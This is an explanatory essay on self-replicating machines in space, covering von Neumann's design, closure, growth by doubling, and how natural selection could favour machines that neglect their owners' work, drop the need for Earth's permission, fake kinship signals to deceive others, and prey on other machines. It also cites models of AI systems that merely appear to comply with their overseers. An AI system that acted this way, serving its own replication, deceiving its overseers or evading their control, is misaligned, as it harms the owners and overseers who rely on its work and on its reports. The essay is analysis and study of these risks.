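# Competition and predation among self-replicating machines in space

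## What is a self-replicating machine, and why would one be sent into space?

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or system of machines that builds working copies of itself from the materials around it. Scientists and engineers have proposed sending replicators into space since the 1970s, because one small machine on the Moon, or near another star, could multiply there into an industry far too heavy to launch. Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock and sunlight. If somebody does, and the copies differ in ways they pass on to their own copies, natural selection could act on the machines as it acts on organisms. Some authors conclude that the machines would come to serve their own reproduction instead of their builders' purposes, and that some would survive by taking others apart.

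*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, traces the idea of self-replicating interstellar probes in the scientific literature to a 1974 paper by Arbib. He imagined machines that would build themselves out of interstellar gas and spread from their home planet in a growing sphere. In the same passage he asked, "What if they start to mutate?" Whether they could mutate depends on how they copy themselves.

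### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of how a machine could copy itself. The machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of symbols to duplicate. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) explains how this answers a common objection that self-replication is impossible because the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

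His machine consists of a constructor, a copier and a controller, together with a tape that holds the description. Call the constructor A, the copier B and the controller C, and write φ(X) for a tape that describes some machine X. Given φ(X), the constructor builds X. Given the same tape, the copier makes a second φ(X) without interpreting any of it. Now load the machine with φ(A+B+C), which is its own description. The controller starts the constructor, which builds a new A+B+C with no tape inside. Then it starts the copier, puts the fresh tape into the new machine and switches that machine on. The whole cycle is:

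(A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C) → two machines, each (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C)

The tape nowhere describes itself. It has no need to, since the copier supplies the offspring's tape by plain duplication.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes two forms that von Neumann gave to this scheme. In the first, which he treated only informally, a machine moves about in a sea of spare parts, picks up a part, checks it against the tape and throws it back if it is the wrong one. The second is set on an endless checkerboard in which every square takes one of 29 states. He proved that one pattern of squares on this board can build any passive pattern, including a duplicate of itself. The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but it leaves out fuel, wear and the supply of materials.

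The division between body and tape also determines what offspring inherit. If a meteorite bends one of a replicator's arms, its offspring still gets a straight arm, because the tape describes a straight one. The damaged parent may build poorly, but the tape it passes on is intact. If a symbol on the tape changes, however, the constructor builds the altered part, the copier duplicates the altered symbol, and every later generation receives both. Such a change is a mutation, whether a stray particle caused it or an engineer on Earth transmitted it as an improvement. A replicator and all its descendants form a lineage.

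Many mutations in φ(A+B+C) would end the lineage, because a machine with a faulty constructor or copier cannot reproduce. But the tape may also describe a further machine, D, which does some other job. A mutation in the description of D produces offspring that copy themselves just as well but do that job differently. Taylor and Dorin stress that von Neumann wanted heritable mutations to be possible, because he saw them as a way that machines could become more complex over generations.

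Freitas and Gilbreath discuss replicators that could instead inspect their own bodies and build from what they found, in which case the offspring would inherit the bent arm. They also consider machines that add what they have learned to the program before passing it on. For a real factory, though, they favour a simplified version of von Neumann's scheme, in which the machine reads a single tape once to build its offspring and once to copy the tape.

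### Closure

Von Neumann's machine finds its parts ready-made, whereas a machine on the Moon would have to make them from soil. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicator can supply without outside help, and it is the hardest thing to achieve in practice. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent for particular production tasks. The remainder, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Instructions can also come from outside, as when a factory makes all its own hardware but receives commands by radio.

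One difficulty in designing a self-replicating machine is that every part needs a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Gilbreath give the condition for this list of parts to be finite. If making each part requires, on average, one or more new parts, the list grows without limit. If it requires a smaller number m, a design that begins with N parts converges on a total of N(1 + m + m² + …) = N/(1 − m). With m at 0.9, a thousand parts become ten thousand.

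The supply of chemical elements sets a different limit. For each element n, Freitas and Gilbreath define an extraction ratio

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the efficiency with which the factory can extract it. Rₙ is then the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process, for the sake of that element, to make one kilogram of machine. The scarcest element relative to need fixes the total. A replicator with the chemical make-up of American industry, 84 elements in all, would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of itself. A factory designed around 18 elements would need 45. Yet each design that the team examined passed 90 per cent closure at a ratio somewhere between 2 and 14, so nearly all the digging goes into the last few per cent. A designer might well prefer to ship the vitamins.

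No physical machine has come close to building a complete copy of itself from raw materials it gathers. The final chapter of *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, *The Next Evolution*, distinguishes production closure (the machine can make all of its components) from material closure (it can gather all of its raw materials on site). It describes a general-purpose physical replicator with full material closure as "a distant dream".

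### Growth by doubling

The main attraction of self-replicating machines is exponential growth. The first replicator to reach a site is called the seed, and all later copies there descend from it. If every replicator makes one copy of itself in each generation time τ and keeps working, a single seed becomes 2^(t/τ) machines after a time t. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated this growth for a lunar factory with a generation time of one year, after a first year spent entirely on setting up the seed.

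| Working years since landing | Doublings | Factories | Output (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 9 | 512 | 51,200 |
| 15 | 14 | 16,384 | 1,638,400 |
| 20 | 19 | 524,288 | 52,428,800 |

The team counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be in the dark for half of every lunar month. Growth could be faster than the table shows if all existing factories worked together on the next one. The Nth copy would then take only 1/N of a year, and ten working years would yield 12,367 factories producing more than 1.2 million tons a year. The team's claim that output could reach a million tons a year in ten years is based on this best case.

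The factories cannot keep doubling forever, because a factory surrounded by its own copies has no fresh ground to dig. Taneja and Walsh, two participants in the summer study, calculated that units packed together on a plane can double only for as many generations as each unit has sides, after which the population grows roughly as the square of time. Freitas and Gilbreath replied that internal transport could keep the enclosed factories supplied and postpone the slowdown. But about three billion seeds would cover the entire Moon, and a population that doubled every year would reach that number in 32 years.

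### The lunar factory and the interstellar probe

The case for sending self-replicating machines into space rests largely on how much sooner they could finish large projects. A 1979 NASA workshop considered how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from a 100-ton payload. It found that a factory that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, while one that could also copy itself would need fewer than 20. According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA's administrator Robert Frosch then pressed the 1980 summer study to take self-replication seriously, and four of its members left another group to work on it.

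Their design has become the standard picture of a replicator in space. A 100-ton seed would land and unfold over one working year into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to lay a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and haul it to a chemical sector, which would separate it into usable elements. A fabrication sector would turn these into parts, an assembly sector would join the parts into machines, and mobile robots would install the new machines at the rim. A central computer would run the work, and a canopy of solar cells overhead would supply about 1.7 megawatts. The factory would widen year by year, and it could also build complete seeds and send them to other parts of the Moon. Once large enough, it would switch from growth to production and deliver oxygen, metals, solar cells or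 spacecraft parts.

These figures are rough. The team settled on 100 tons partly because NASA could foreseeably land that much, and partly because it fell between estimates for simpler lunar factories and for the much larger seed of an interstellar mission. It chose the one-year generation time on similar grounds. When the team added up the components, it got totals from 63 to 146 tons. Freitas and Gilbreath present the design as a proof of principle with crude numbers, then ask how such machines might evolve and how people might keep control of them.

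*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) outlines a probe, a replicator that travels between stars and copies itself where it arrives. A fusion-driven ship would set down a seed of about 443 tons on a moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years the seed would grow into a factory, which would then build one new probe every 500 years.

The idea of self-replicating probes sharpened the Fermi paradox, the older puzzle of why nobody has found any sign of another civilisation. *Self replicating probes in SETI* argues that if humans are working towards self-replication, other technological species should be too. Their probes could have crossed the galaxy long ago, yet nobody has found a trace of one. In the early 1980s, the physicist Frank Tipler argued for a simple solution, that no such civilisations exist.

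Carl Sagan and William Newman published a rebuttal, and much of the writing about replicators that mutate, compete and destroy one another grew out of the dispute.

### When selection can act

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when its members differ, their offspring tend to inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. The members do not have to be made of living cells, so machines that meet these conditions undergo selection just as animals do.

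Machines would inherit their instructions through von Neumann's tape, and errors in copying it would produce variation unless engineers could prevent them. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that a lunar factory's replication program would run to at most about 10¹² bits. A copier that misread one bit in a trillion would introduce an average of one error into each new tape of that length. Most errors would have no effect or do harm, but one might shorten a factory's generation time from 1.1 years to 1 year. Starting from equal numbers, the faster lineage would outnumber the slower one by a factor of 2^(t/11) after t years, so the ratio would double every 11 years. After 33 years of unrestricted growth, the ratio would be eight to one, even if no machine had interfered with another.

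The two lineages in this example are competitors because they draw on the same soil, sunlight or ground, and what one takes is unavailable to the other. Replicators could also affect each other more directly. A predator is a machine that dismantles other working machines, its prey, for their parts or energy. It would need to determine the type and arrangement of the components in a machine it encounters, an ability that Freitas and Gilbreath list among those that theory allows. A parasite is a replicator that copies itself by using another's working machinery without destroying it at once. Their model for it is the virus, which has no machinery to read its own genes and relies on a living cell to read them. Machines are vulnerable in the same way because a constructor builds whatever the tape describes, so a parasite might consist of little more than a tape and some means of getting it into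 the host.

Taylor and Dorin sort replicators by the purpose people want them to serve. Standard-replicators are meant to copy themselves faithfully. Evo-replicators are meant to evolve, for instance to reach abilities that nobody knows how to design. Maker-replicators are factories that manufacture other goods as well as copies of themselves, and the people who work on them usually regard evolution as a danger to prevent through engineering. Von Neumann wanted a machine that would both manufacture and evolve, while the NASA factory is a maker-replicator. These categories are based on what designers intend, so a factory that copies a long tape and shares the Moon with its own descendants could meet the conditions for selection even if its designers didn't want it to evolve.

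## Why would selection favour machines that work for themselves?

A lunar factory has to divide its output between goods for its owners and copies of itself. Metal used in solar cells for Earth cannot go into the next factory, so a factory that neglects its assigned work can finish its next copy sooner. If its offspring inherit this behaviour, they also copy themselves sooner, and in time most factories may descend from it.

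Freitas and Gilbreath make this argument in the NASA study under the heading "Sociobiology of machines". Sociobiology explains social behaviour as a product of natural selection. Its critics kept asking where in the genome selfishness or distrust of strangers could be found. The NASA team thought this question was easy to answer for machines, because a machine's behaviour comes from its program. Evolutionary predictions might therefore fit machines better than they fit animals. Here, words such as selfishness, help and deceit describe only how a behaviour affects the number of copies, and they can apply to a machine that has no desire to reproduce.

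A factory far from Earth must find its own materials, plan its power supply, repair itself and decide when to build a copy of itself. Its designers would therefore have to give it some rule for weighing copying against other work. Selection would act on the behaviour this rule produces, and a mutation in the rule would be enough for selection to start favouring machines that work for themselves.

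### How quickly neglect could spread

Suppose that a machine doubles its numbers every year if all its output goes into copying. Machines of type A give half their output to their owners, so they take two years to double. Machines of type B give a tenth and double in about 1.1 years. After t years, the two populations are

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(0.5t) and B(t) = B₀ × 2^(0.9t)

and the ratio of B to A has grown by a factor of 2^(0.4t), which means that it doubles every two and a half years. If type B starts as one machine in a million, it needs about 20 such doublings to draw level, or 50 years. By then, type A has itself grown about 30 million-fold.

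The Moon would fill up before type B could catch up. If a million type A factories and one type B factory began to multiply there, they would reach the limit of about three billion after 23 years, and only 600 in every million would be type B. If the difference between the types were smaller, type B would take even longer to catch up. If it gave its owners 45 per cent instead of 10 per cent, it would need 400 years. By then type A would have to grow by a factor of 10⁶⁰, which would take more matter than the observable universe contains.

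Once the ground is full, a factory can add a copy only where an old machine has worn out. A simple model shows what happens next. Let both types wear out at the same rate, and let them fill the vacant sites in proportion to the effort they put into copying. Type B then rises from 600 in a million to half the population in about ten machine lifetimes. If machines last 20 years, this takes two centuries, and if they last a thousand years, it takes ten thousand. If repairs keep every machine running for good, the proportions never change. (Type B would spread faster if it could also clear working machines off their sites.)

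The plan for the NASA factory, which puts growth before production, is more vulnerable to neglect than this example. Suppose that after 20 working years the owners order all 524,288 factories to stop copying themselves and start producing, but a fault keeps one factory from responding. Its line continues to double, and after 19 more working years it is as numerous as all the other factories combined. The Moon still has plenty of room for the total of about a million factories.

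These figures are calculated, but the same process has occurred in living replicators. Making chemicals for industry slows the growth of engineered bacteria. In *Diverse genetic error modes constrain large-scale bio-based production*, Rugbjerg, Myling-Petersen and colleagues (2018) grew *Escherichia coli* that produced mevalonic acid to simulate an industrial fermentation. Within 70 generations, the populations had stopped producing the acid entirely and grew faster as a result. Sequencing showed that several recurring kinds of mutation had broken the production pathway.

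*Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit* models such failures using the burden, which is the percentage by which the assigned work slows a cell's replication, and the chance per division of a mutation that ends the work and removes the burden. Mutants are very rare at first and then take over rapidly. Type A's burden, measured the same way, is 44 per cent compared with type B.

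The comparison with bacteria makes the argument look stronger than it is in one respect. A fermentation tank holds so many cells that even a very rare mutation soon appears. If the fault that produces type B occurs once in a million copies, the first case could take a long time to appear in a population of a few thousand factories.

### Kin and strangers

A remote factory will sometimes meet a machine that disrupts its work, and it needs a way to tell which machines to support. The NASA team proposed that the factory should examine the other machine's structure. If the structure matches its own, the factory should repair the machine, supply it and put it to work. If the structure differs greatly, it would be prudent to dismantle the machine, even if it is a damaged machine that the factory itself made.

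The team then pointed out that this behaviour could spread without anyone programming it. A machine that happened to repair its own kind and to disable others would leave more descendants than one that treated all machines alike. The biology comes from William Hamilton, who showed in 1964 how a gene can spread by making an animal help its relatives, since they are likely to carry the same gene. The condition for it to spread is

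r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the helper's gene. A machine copies its whole tape into its offspring, so r is close to 1. If a repair costs the parent a tenth of a copy and gains the offspring a fifth, the habit of making such repairs will spread. For an animal whose young carry half its genes, the same exchange would only break even.

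The step is weaker when machines help every machine that looks like them. A new mutation for helping is rare at first, and the machines that lack it have almost the same design as those that carry it. A carrier that repairs any lookalike therefore spends most of its effort on machines without the mutation, so r is close to zero. The habit can spread only if most of the help reaches the helper's own descendants, perhaps because they stand next to it. But neighbours also compete for ground. On a crowded Moon, a repaired offspring may occupy a site that another offspring would have taken, in which case the parent gains nothing. Kin preference should therefore evolve most easily at the outer edge of a spreading population, where unused ground begins.

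Any test of kinship also needs a margin for error, because copies will differ slightly. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) suggests that designers could define "self" as a neighbourhood in the space of possible designs, so that a machine with a small mutation still counts. Over many generations, however, related machines can stop recognising each other under this definition. Suppose machines tolerate up to ten differences and each generation adds one new difference to each line of descent. Two lines from a common ancestor will differ in twelve places after six generations. Cousins from the two lines would then no longer recognise each other as kin, even though every machine would still recognise its own parent and offspring.

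### False signs and mutual help

Close inspection becomes dangerous once machines dismantle strangers, because a machine that submits to it reveals whether it is friend or foe. The NASA team expected machines to rely instead on outward signs of kinship, such as a signal or a way of behaving, which are easier to fake than a structure. An unrelated machine that gives the right sign can obtain repairs, materials or energy from others and use what it saves to make more copies of itself. It could also use the sign to get close enough to take the other machine apart. If the false sign is part of the program, the offspring inherit it, and the number of deceptive machines grows.

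As deceivers become more common, machines that can detect them gain an advantage, because the others spend more of their time servicing deceivers and have less left for making their own copies. The team did not work out where this contest would end. Deceit probably works best when it is rare, since each new deceiver competes for the same helpers and makes detection more useful to the other machines.

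An engineer might replace the sign with a secret code that strangers could not guess, but each machine would copy the code to its descendants along with the rest of its tape. A descendant that no longer helped others would still have the code and could keep receiving help from its relatives, so cheats of the same lineage would be the hardest to exclude.

Unrelated machines may also come to help each other. The NASA team drew on Robert Trivers, who argued in 1971 that selection can favour help between unrelated individuals if they live long, stay in contact and depend on each other. The team's example is a person who saves another from drowning by holding out a branch, at little risk to the helper and great benefit to the swimmer. Suppose that a repair takes one factory ten days of work and saves its neighbour a hundred. The helper gains on average if the chance that the neighbour will one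 day return an equal favour is greater than one in ten.

Lunar factories would seem to meet these conditions well because they cannot move away from their neighbours, but interstellar probes meet them badly because they part and may never meet again. Mutual help also requires a machine to remember who helped it, judge whether a partner can return the help, and estimate how long both will last. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that advanced machines would be good at this. He estimated that a person can maintain relationships with about two hundred others, whereas a machine could remember the conduct of billions, as a credit bureau does. Trustworthy machines would then find partners for exchanges and joint projects far more easily than cheats.

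People get none of this help unless they have something to offer in return. The NASA team suggested that people might lose the right to command machines with such social habits and ought to set them free. It did not claim that these machines would serve human purposes.

### Independence from Earth

The NASA passage deals mainly with relations among machines, and Moravec extended the story to machines that no longer need people. He imagined companies sending small seeds to asteroids, where they grow into research divisions that transmit new product designs to Earth. If the parent company fails, its division has no owner. It pays no taxes and has no human customers, so its built-in laws rarely apply, and they fade as the division redesigns itself. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

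In this story, the machines become independent because a company goes bankrupt. Selection could also produce independence while the owners are still in business, although this is inferred from the NASA argument rather than stated in it. Suppose two lineages each need a year to build a copy, but one also waits an average of three months for parts from Earth. The self-sufficient lineage doubles every year and the other every 15 months, so the ratio of self-sufficient machines to dependent ones doubles every five years. If the shipments stop, only the self-sufficient lineage can keep copying itself.

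However, making every part on site can slow replication. If making the last few parts there adds four months to each copy and waiting for a shipment adds only three, selection favours the lineage that depends on Earth. Owners who deliver on time therefore keep their factories running and also remove the advantage of doing without shipments.

A self-replicating machine could lose its need for permission much more easily than its need for parts. If a factory must receive a signal from Earth before making each copy, a single altered instruction might let it proceed without one. On the Moon, this would save little time unless the owners were slow to answer. A probe a hundred light years away would wait 200 years for a reply, on top of the 500 years that Freitas's design takes to build each new probe, so a lineage that did not need permission would gain a considerable lead.

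The idea that dependence on people might restrain machines is much older than spaceflight. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes how the English writer Samuel Butler, in his 1863 letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, expected machines to succeed us but treat us kindly, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. By his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he feared that machines were already living as parasites on the people who improved them for profit. Around 1867, the future economist Alfred Marshall described a machine that might make others like itself, with slight accidental variations. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest, and Marshall recognised that natural selection would then be "in full operation". In 1929, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined inhabited globes in space that built more globes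 and competed for sunlight and asteroid matter, until some left the solar system. Of the early writers Taylor and Dorin survey, only Karel Čapek seriously considered that people might control how machines reproduce. In his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the besieged humans hold the only document that explains how to make more robots.

### Owners as breeders

Čapek's humans had real power because owners can decide which machines multiply, even if engineers cannot prevent the machines from differing. A dairy farmer does the same by breeding from the cows that give the most milk, regardless of how well those cows would fare in the wild.

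In the example of types A and B, the owners have to find and scrap 24 per cent of type B machines each year to stop them from gaining on type A while both types are growing freely. Once machines have filled the Moon, if each lasts 20 years, scrapping 4 per cent a year is enough while type B is rare, because type B can expand only into vacant sites. Owners who cull more than this make type B decline.

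Biotechnologists have tried a method that needs no inspector: they tie a cell's multiplication to its output, so that high producers multiply fastest. *The future of self-selecting and stable fermentations* (Rugbjerg and Olsson, 2020) discusses doing this by rerouting the cell's metabolism or by giving it a sensor for the product. *Synthetic Addiction Extends the Productive Life Time* (Enrico Bena, Grob and colleagues, 2018) comments on a version that makes engineered *E. coli* "addicted" to their product, which keeps the population productive for longer. A lunar factory might similarly have a copying routine that cannot start until the factory has delivered its quota. This helps only as long as the link survives mutation, since a factory that copied itself without delivering anything would regain its advantage over those that deliver.

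Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, give the most exact account of when owners can win. Their model concerns AI systems, but its logic carries over to factories. Some AI systems spend a fraction c of their resources on a service to people, while others spend everything on their own replication. People reward those that serve with probability s, and by mistake reward the others with probability 1 − s. If the reward is worth B, as a fraction of what a system normally earns, then selection favours full service when

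(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of the reward in place of relatedness. Suppose that service uses 40 per cent of a system's resources. If people identify the servers correctly nine times in ten, the reward must be worth at least half of normal earnings. If they are right six times in ten, it must be worth at least twice normal earnings, and if they are only guessing, no reward is large enough. Lo and Zhao also find that when people judge imperfectly, severe penalties can favour systems that merely appear to comply. The owners of a lunar factory have an advantage here because they can weigh the metal that arrives instead of relying on the factory's reports.

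*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that the intentions of human designers will soon become irrelevant because many generations of AI could pass within minutes and competition will favour selfish ones. This argument is weaker for a 100-ton factory that takes a year to copy itself, since its owners could inspect every copy before it made another. It is stronger for small machines that copy themselves quickly, and for probes so distant that several generations could pass before a report reached home. Where there are many owners, each may also prefer to leave the inspections to the others. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can eliminate the people who make the effort to discriminate, because everyone shares the benefits.

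Rewards and punishments also work only if machines still need something from people. Lo and Zhao show this with a case in which people give no rewards in normal times but help systems recover from failures that strike a whole lineage at once. If such a failure occurs in one generation out of fifty, service uses 5 per cent of resources, and people restore only those that served, then selection favours a lineage that serves 40 per cent of the time. Service acts as insurance against these failures, so it becomes less valuable if the lineage can also repair itself. Once the lineage's own capacity for recovery reaches about 41 per cent of what people can provide, selection favours no service at all.

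A factory in space may depend on Earth for vitamin parts, the components it cannot make itself. Owners who ship them only to productive factories are selecting for production. Raising closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make, from 95 to 100 per cent saves the cost of those shipments, but it also removes the owners' simplest means of deciding which factories multiply.

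## Why would some machines come to prey on others?

A factory that needs refined metal, motors and circuit boards can make them from soil or take them from another factory that has already made them. Animals get the compounds they need by eating organisms that have already built them. In *Astrobiology*, a review of research on life beyond Earth, Chyba and Hand (2005) asked why self-replicating machines should be any different. They credit the idea to a private suggestion from the biologist S. R. Palumbi.

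Tipler argued that no other civilisations exist, because their self-replicating probes would quickly have filled the galaxy. One objection is that such calculations assume the probes keep multiplying exponentially and ignore ecology. There is no reason to expect evolving probes to keep the behaviour their builders gave them, because evolving things change in whatever way improves their immediate fitness. If some became predators, a food chain would form. By the standard equations of ecology, the population would then grow more slowly and take longer to spread from star to star.

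Chyba and Hand suggest, in the form of a question, that some machines would come to prey on others, but they give no reason to think that predation would be advantageous. They place the burden of proof on anyone who expects evolving probes to behave as designed for millions of years. They also admit that nobody can choose the parameters of a predator-prey model for such machines with confidence, so they do not estimate how much the machines' spread would slow.

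In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) writes that cannibalising another probe is likely to be the most energy-efficient way for a probe to copy itself. He assumes this without comparing the energy that different methods would need, because his paper is about how many probes would survive once predators existed.

### Is another machine the cheapest source of parts?

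The NASA lunar factory gives a rough idea of how much energy a predator could save. Its solar cells supply 1.7 megawatts, and it builds a 100-ton copy of itself in a working year. If all the power goes into the copy, each kilogram takes about 540 megajoules, or 150 kilowatt-hours. This energy is used to dig the soil, separate the elements, and shape and assemble the parts.

A predator could skip some of these steps, depending on how much of its prey it can use. If it melts the prey down, it avoids the digging and most of the chemistry. On Earth, remelting scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to produce the metal from ore. If the predator can use whole motors and circuit boards, it avoids most of the manufacturing too. It still has to assemble its copy, and it must also capture the prey and take it apart.

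The saving is greatest for scarce elements. The NASA factory built from 18 elements has to process 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to obtain enough of the scarcest one, while a kilogram of another factory of the same design already contains enough. A solar-powered predator would resemble a Venus flytrap, which gets its energy from sunlight and catches insects for the nitrogen that its soil lacks.

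Vitamin parts, which a machine needs but cannot make, are an extreme case. If Earth stopped sending microelectronics, a lunar factory could get them only from other factories. Predation would then be the only way to keep copying, but it could not increase the total number of factories, because each new one would use chips from an old one.

A machine that lived entirely by predation could also do without mining robots and a chemical plant, so it would have less to copy. But *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* points out that a mutation that turns a probe into a predator is unlikely to also remove its ability to use raw materials. The first predators would probably still carry all their mining equipment and prey on other machines when that offered a better return than mining.

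Forgan's premise is about energy, but selection depends on how quickly a machine copies itself. Where sunlight is plentiful, a method that wastes energy can still spread if it is faster.

### When an attack would pay

Ecologists have used foraging theory since the 1960s to predict which foods an animal will eat. An animal that comes across a possible meal should take it if the net gain, divided by the time it takes to catch and process, is greater than what the animal would gain by spending that time on other food. For a machine whose other food is soil, the condition is

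(pV − L) / h > g

where p is the chance that an attack succeeds, V is the mass of usable parts in the prey, L is the average cost of the damage that the attacker suffers, h is the time an attempt takes, and g is the rate at which the machine can make parts from soil. If it has to travel to its prey, the travel time is added to h.

The NASA factory makes 100 tons of machinery in a year, so g is 274 kilograms a day. The other figures in the table are illustrative, since nobody has data on them. Each victim is a 100-ton factory, an attacker loses an average of 8 tons to damage when it attacks a working machine, and capture and dismantling take 50 days.

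| Target | Parts that fit | Chance of success | Net gain (kg) | Days | Gain per day (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 40% | 0.7 | 20,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Neighbour with fewer matching parts | 30% | 0.7 | 13,000 | 50 | 260 |
| Neighbour with better defences | 40% | 0.5 | 12,000 | 50 | 240 |
| Working factory 30 days away | 40% | 0.7 | 20,000 | 80 | 250 |
| Dead factory 30 days away | 30% | 1 | 30,000 | 80 | 375 |

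A machine gains more from attacking the first neighbour than from mining, but a modest change in compatibility, defence or distance would make mining the better choice. Forgan's premise may therefore hold for a machine surrounded by close relatives but not for one that must search for prey.

The result also depends on the mining rate. If the factory has used up the best soil and its mining rate has fallen by half, to 137 kilograms a day, every attack in the table is a better choice than mining. On a Moon with no free ground left, other factories may be the only source of material. Predation should therefore be rare while the population is small and raw material is plentiful, and become more likely as free ground runs out.

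Prey can make attacks less profitable by defending itself. Suppose a population would double every year without attacks, but one machine in ten is attacked each year. A defence that lowers the attackers' chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5 raises annual survival from 93 to 95 per cent. It is worth having if it uses less than about 4 per cent of a machine's output. In the table, the same defence makes the attack unprofitable. But if attacks then stopped, the defence would waste output, so undefended machines would copy themselves faster, and attacking could become profitable again.

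Selection for defence is also likely to be stronger than selection for attack. In 1979, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit that fails to escape a fox loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only its dinner. The same holds for machines as long as a failed attack leaves the attacker able to copy itself.

Distance is a greater obstacle in space than on the Moon's surface. A predator has to change its velocity to match orbits with prey on another asteroid. If both asteroids circle the Sun at 2.7 times the Earth's distance and their orbits are tilted ten degrees to each other, the change is about 3.2 kilometres a second. With a good chemical rocket, half of the predator's mass at departure would have to be propellant. An ion engine would cut this to about a tenth, but its low thrust would make the journey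 long. If the trip took two years, the 20,000 kilograms gained in the table would come to 26 kilograms a day, less than a tenth of what the machine could have made by staying on its own asteroid and mining.

Chasing a probe between the stars would take impractical amounts of energy. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, and a pursuer starting from rest would need at least as much per kilogram to catch up. That is more than 800,000 times the energy the lunar factory uses to make a kilogram of machinery. Interstellar predators would therefore have to wait where probes stop to copy themselves, and a newly landed seed would probably be an easier target than a full-grown factory.

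Forgan notes that much of the raw material around a star may lie deep in a planet's gravity well, where a probe would have to use energy to fetch it. A predator already in orbit could avoid the descent by taking parts from another machine in a similar orbit.

### Robots that absorb other robots

Whether one machine can use another's parts depends partly on how they are designed. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built at Columbia University from identical bars called Truss Links, any of which can join to any other. Each bar weighs 280 grams, extends from 28 to 43 centimetres, and has its own motors, batteries and wireless connection. A magnetic sphere turns freely at each end, so bars can join at a wide range of angles without precise alignment.

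The team set two conditions for calling a robot's growth a metabolism. The robot may receive physical help only from other robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy, robots and robot parts.

In the main experiment, six links on a sloping course formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle then absorbed the star to form a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, which picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

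The tetrahedron moved 66.5 per cent faster down a ten-degree slope with the stick than without it. Each step covered less ground but took 16 seconds instead of 36. Its speed varied widely, with a standard deviation about three-quarters of the average. Growing did not always make a robot faster. The triangle crawled at little more than a quarter of the speed of a single link, although it could steer, which a single link could not.

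In another trial, a tetrahedron dropped a link that represented one with a dead battery and replaced it with a link it had found. The team also had one robot lift flat pieces from above so that they could close into a new tetrahedron. After 61 trials and several changes to the set-up, this worked in three of the last ten attempts.

People arranged much of this. Operators controlled the links from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a programmed sequence of movements. They chose a course with a ledge and an obstacle because simulations had shown that these would help the robot fold. They adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

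Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, in which the links moved at random, to find out what would happen without an operator. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, and the tetrahedron never appeared. The team argues that more or longer runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron.

The experiments show that a robot can become more capable by taking another robot into its own body. They do not show that this takes fewer resources than making new parts, because people had built all the links, at a material cost of more than 200 dollars each, and the team did not compare the energy each approach uses. The experiments also did not test whether a robot could take in a link that resisted.

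Wyder and colleagues believe that robots can adapt without limit only if engineers build them from a small set of simple modules. They compare these modules to the roughly 20 amino acids from which living things make their proteins. Because foxes and rabbits share those amino acids, a fox can build its body out of a rabbit. Standardising parts so that machines can repair one another would also make the machines easier to prey on.

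### How predation could begin

The shortest route to predation probably starts with the salvage of dead machines. Designers would want factories to reuse wrecks, and the factories may already have the equipment to do it. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), for example, describes plans for a lunar replicator that would recycle the waste of one process as feedstock for another. A salvaging machine needs a test for whether another machine is dead, and predation could begin with a change in that test. Suppose that factories treat a neighbour as dead after 30 days without a signal. A factory with a mutation that shortened the wait to ten days would dismantle working neighbours that had shut down for the two-week lunar night. The mutation would spread if the gain from the extra parts outweighed the loss of relatives.

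The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov imagined something similar in his 1958 story "Crabs on the Island", in which an engineer releases a self-copying metal crab to test Darwin's theory. When the island's metal runs out, the crabs turn on one another. According to the book blog Schlock Value (2021), one kind of crab has no batteries, to save weight, but it shuts down after dark and falls prey to heavier crabs.

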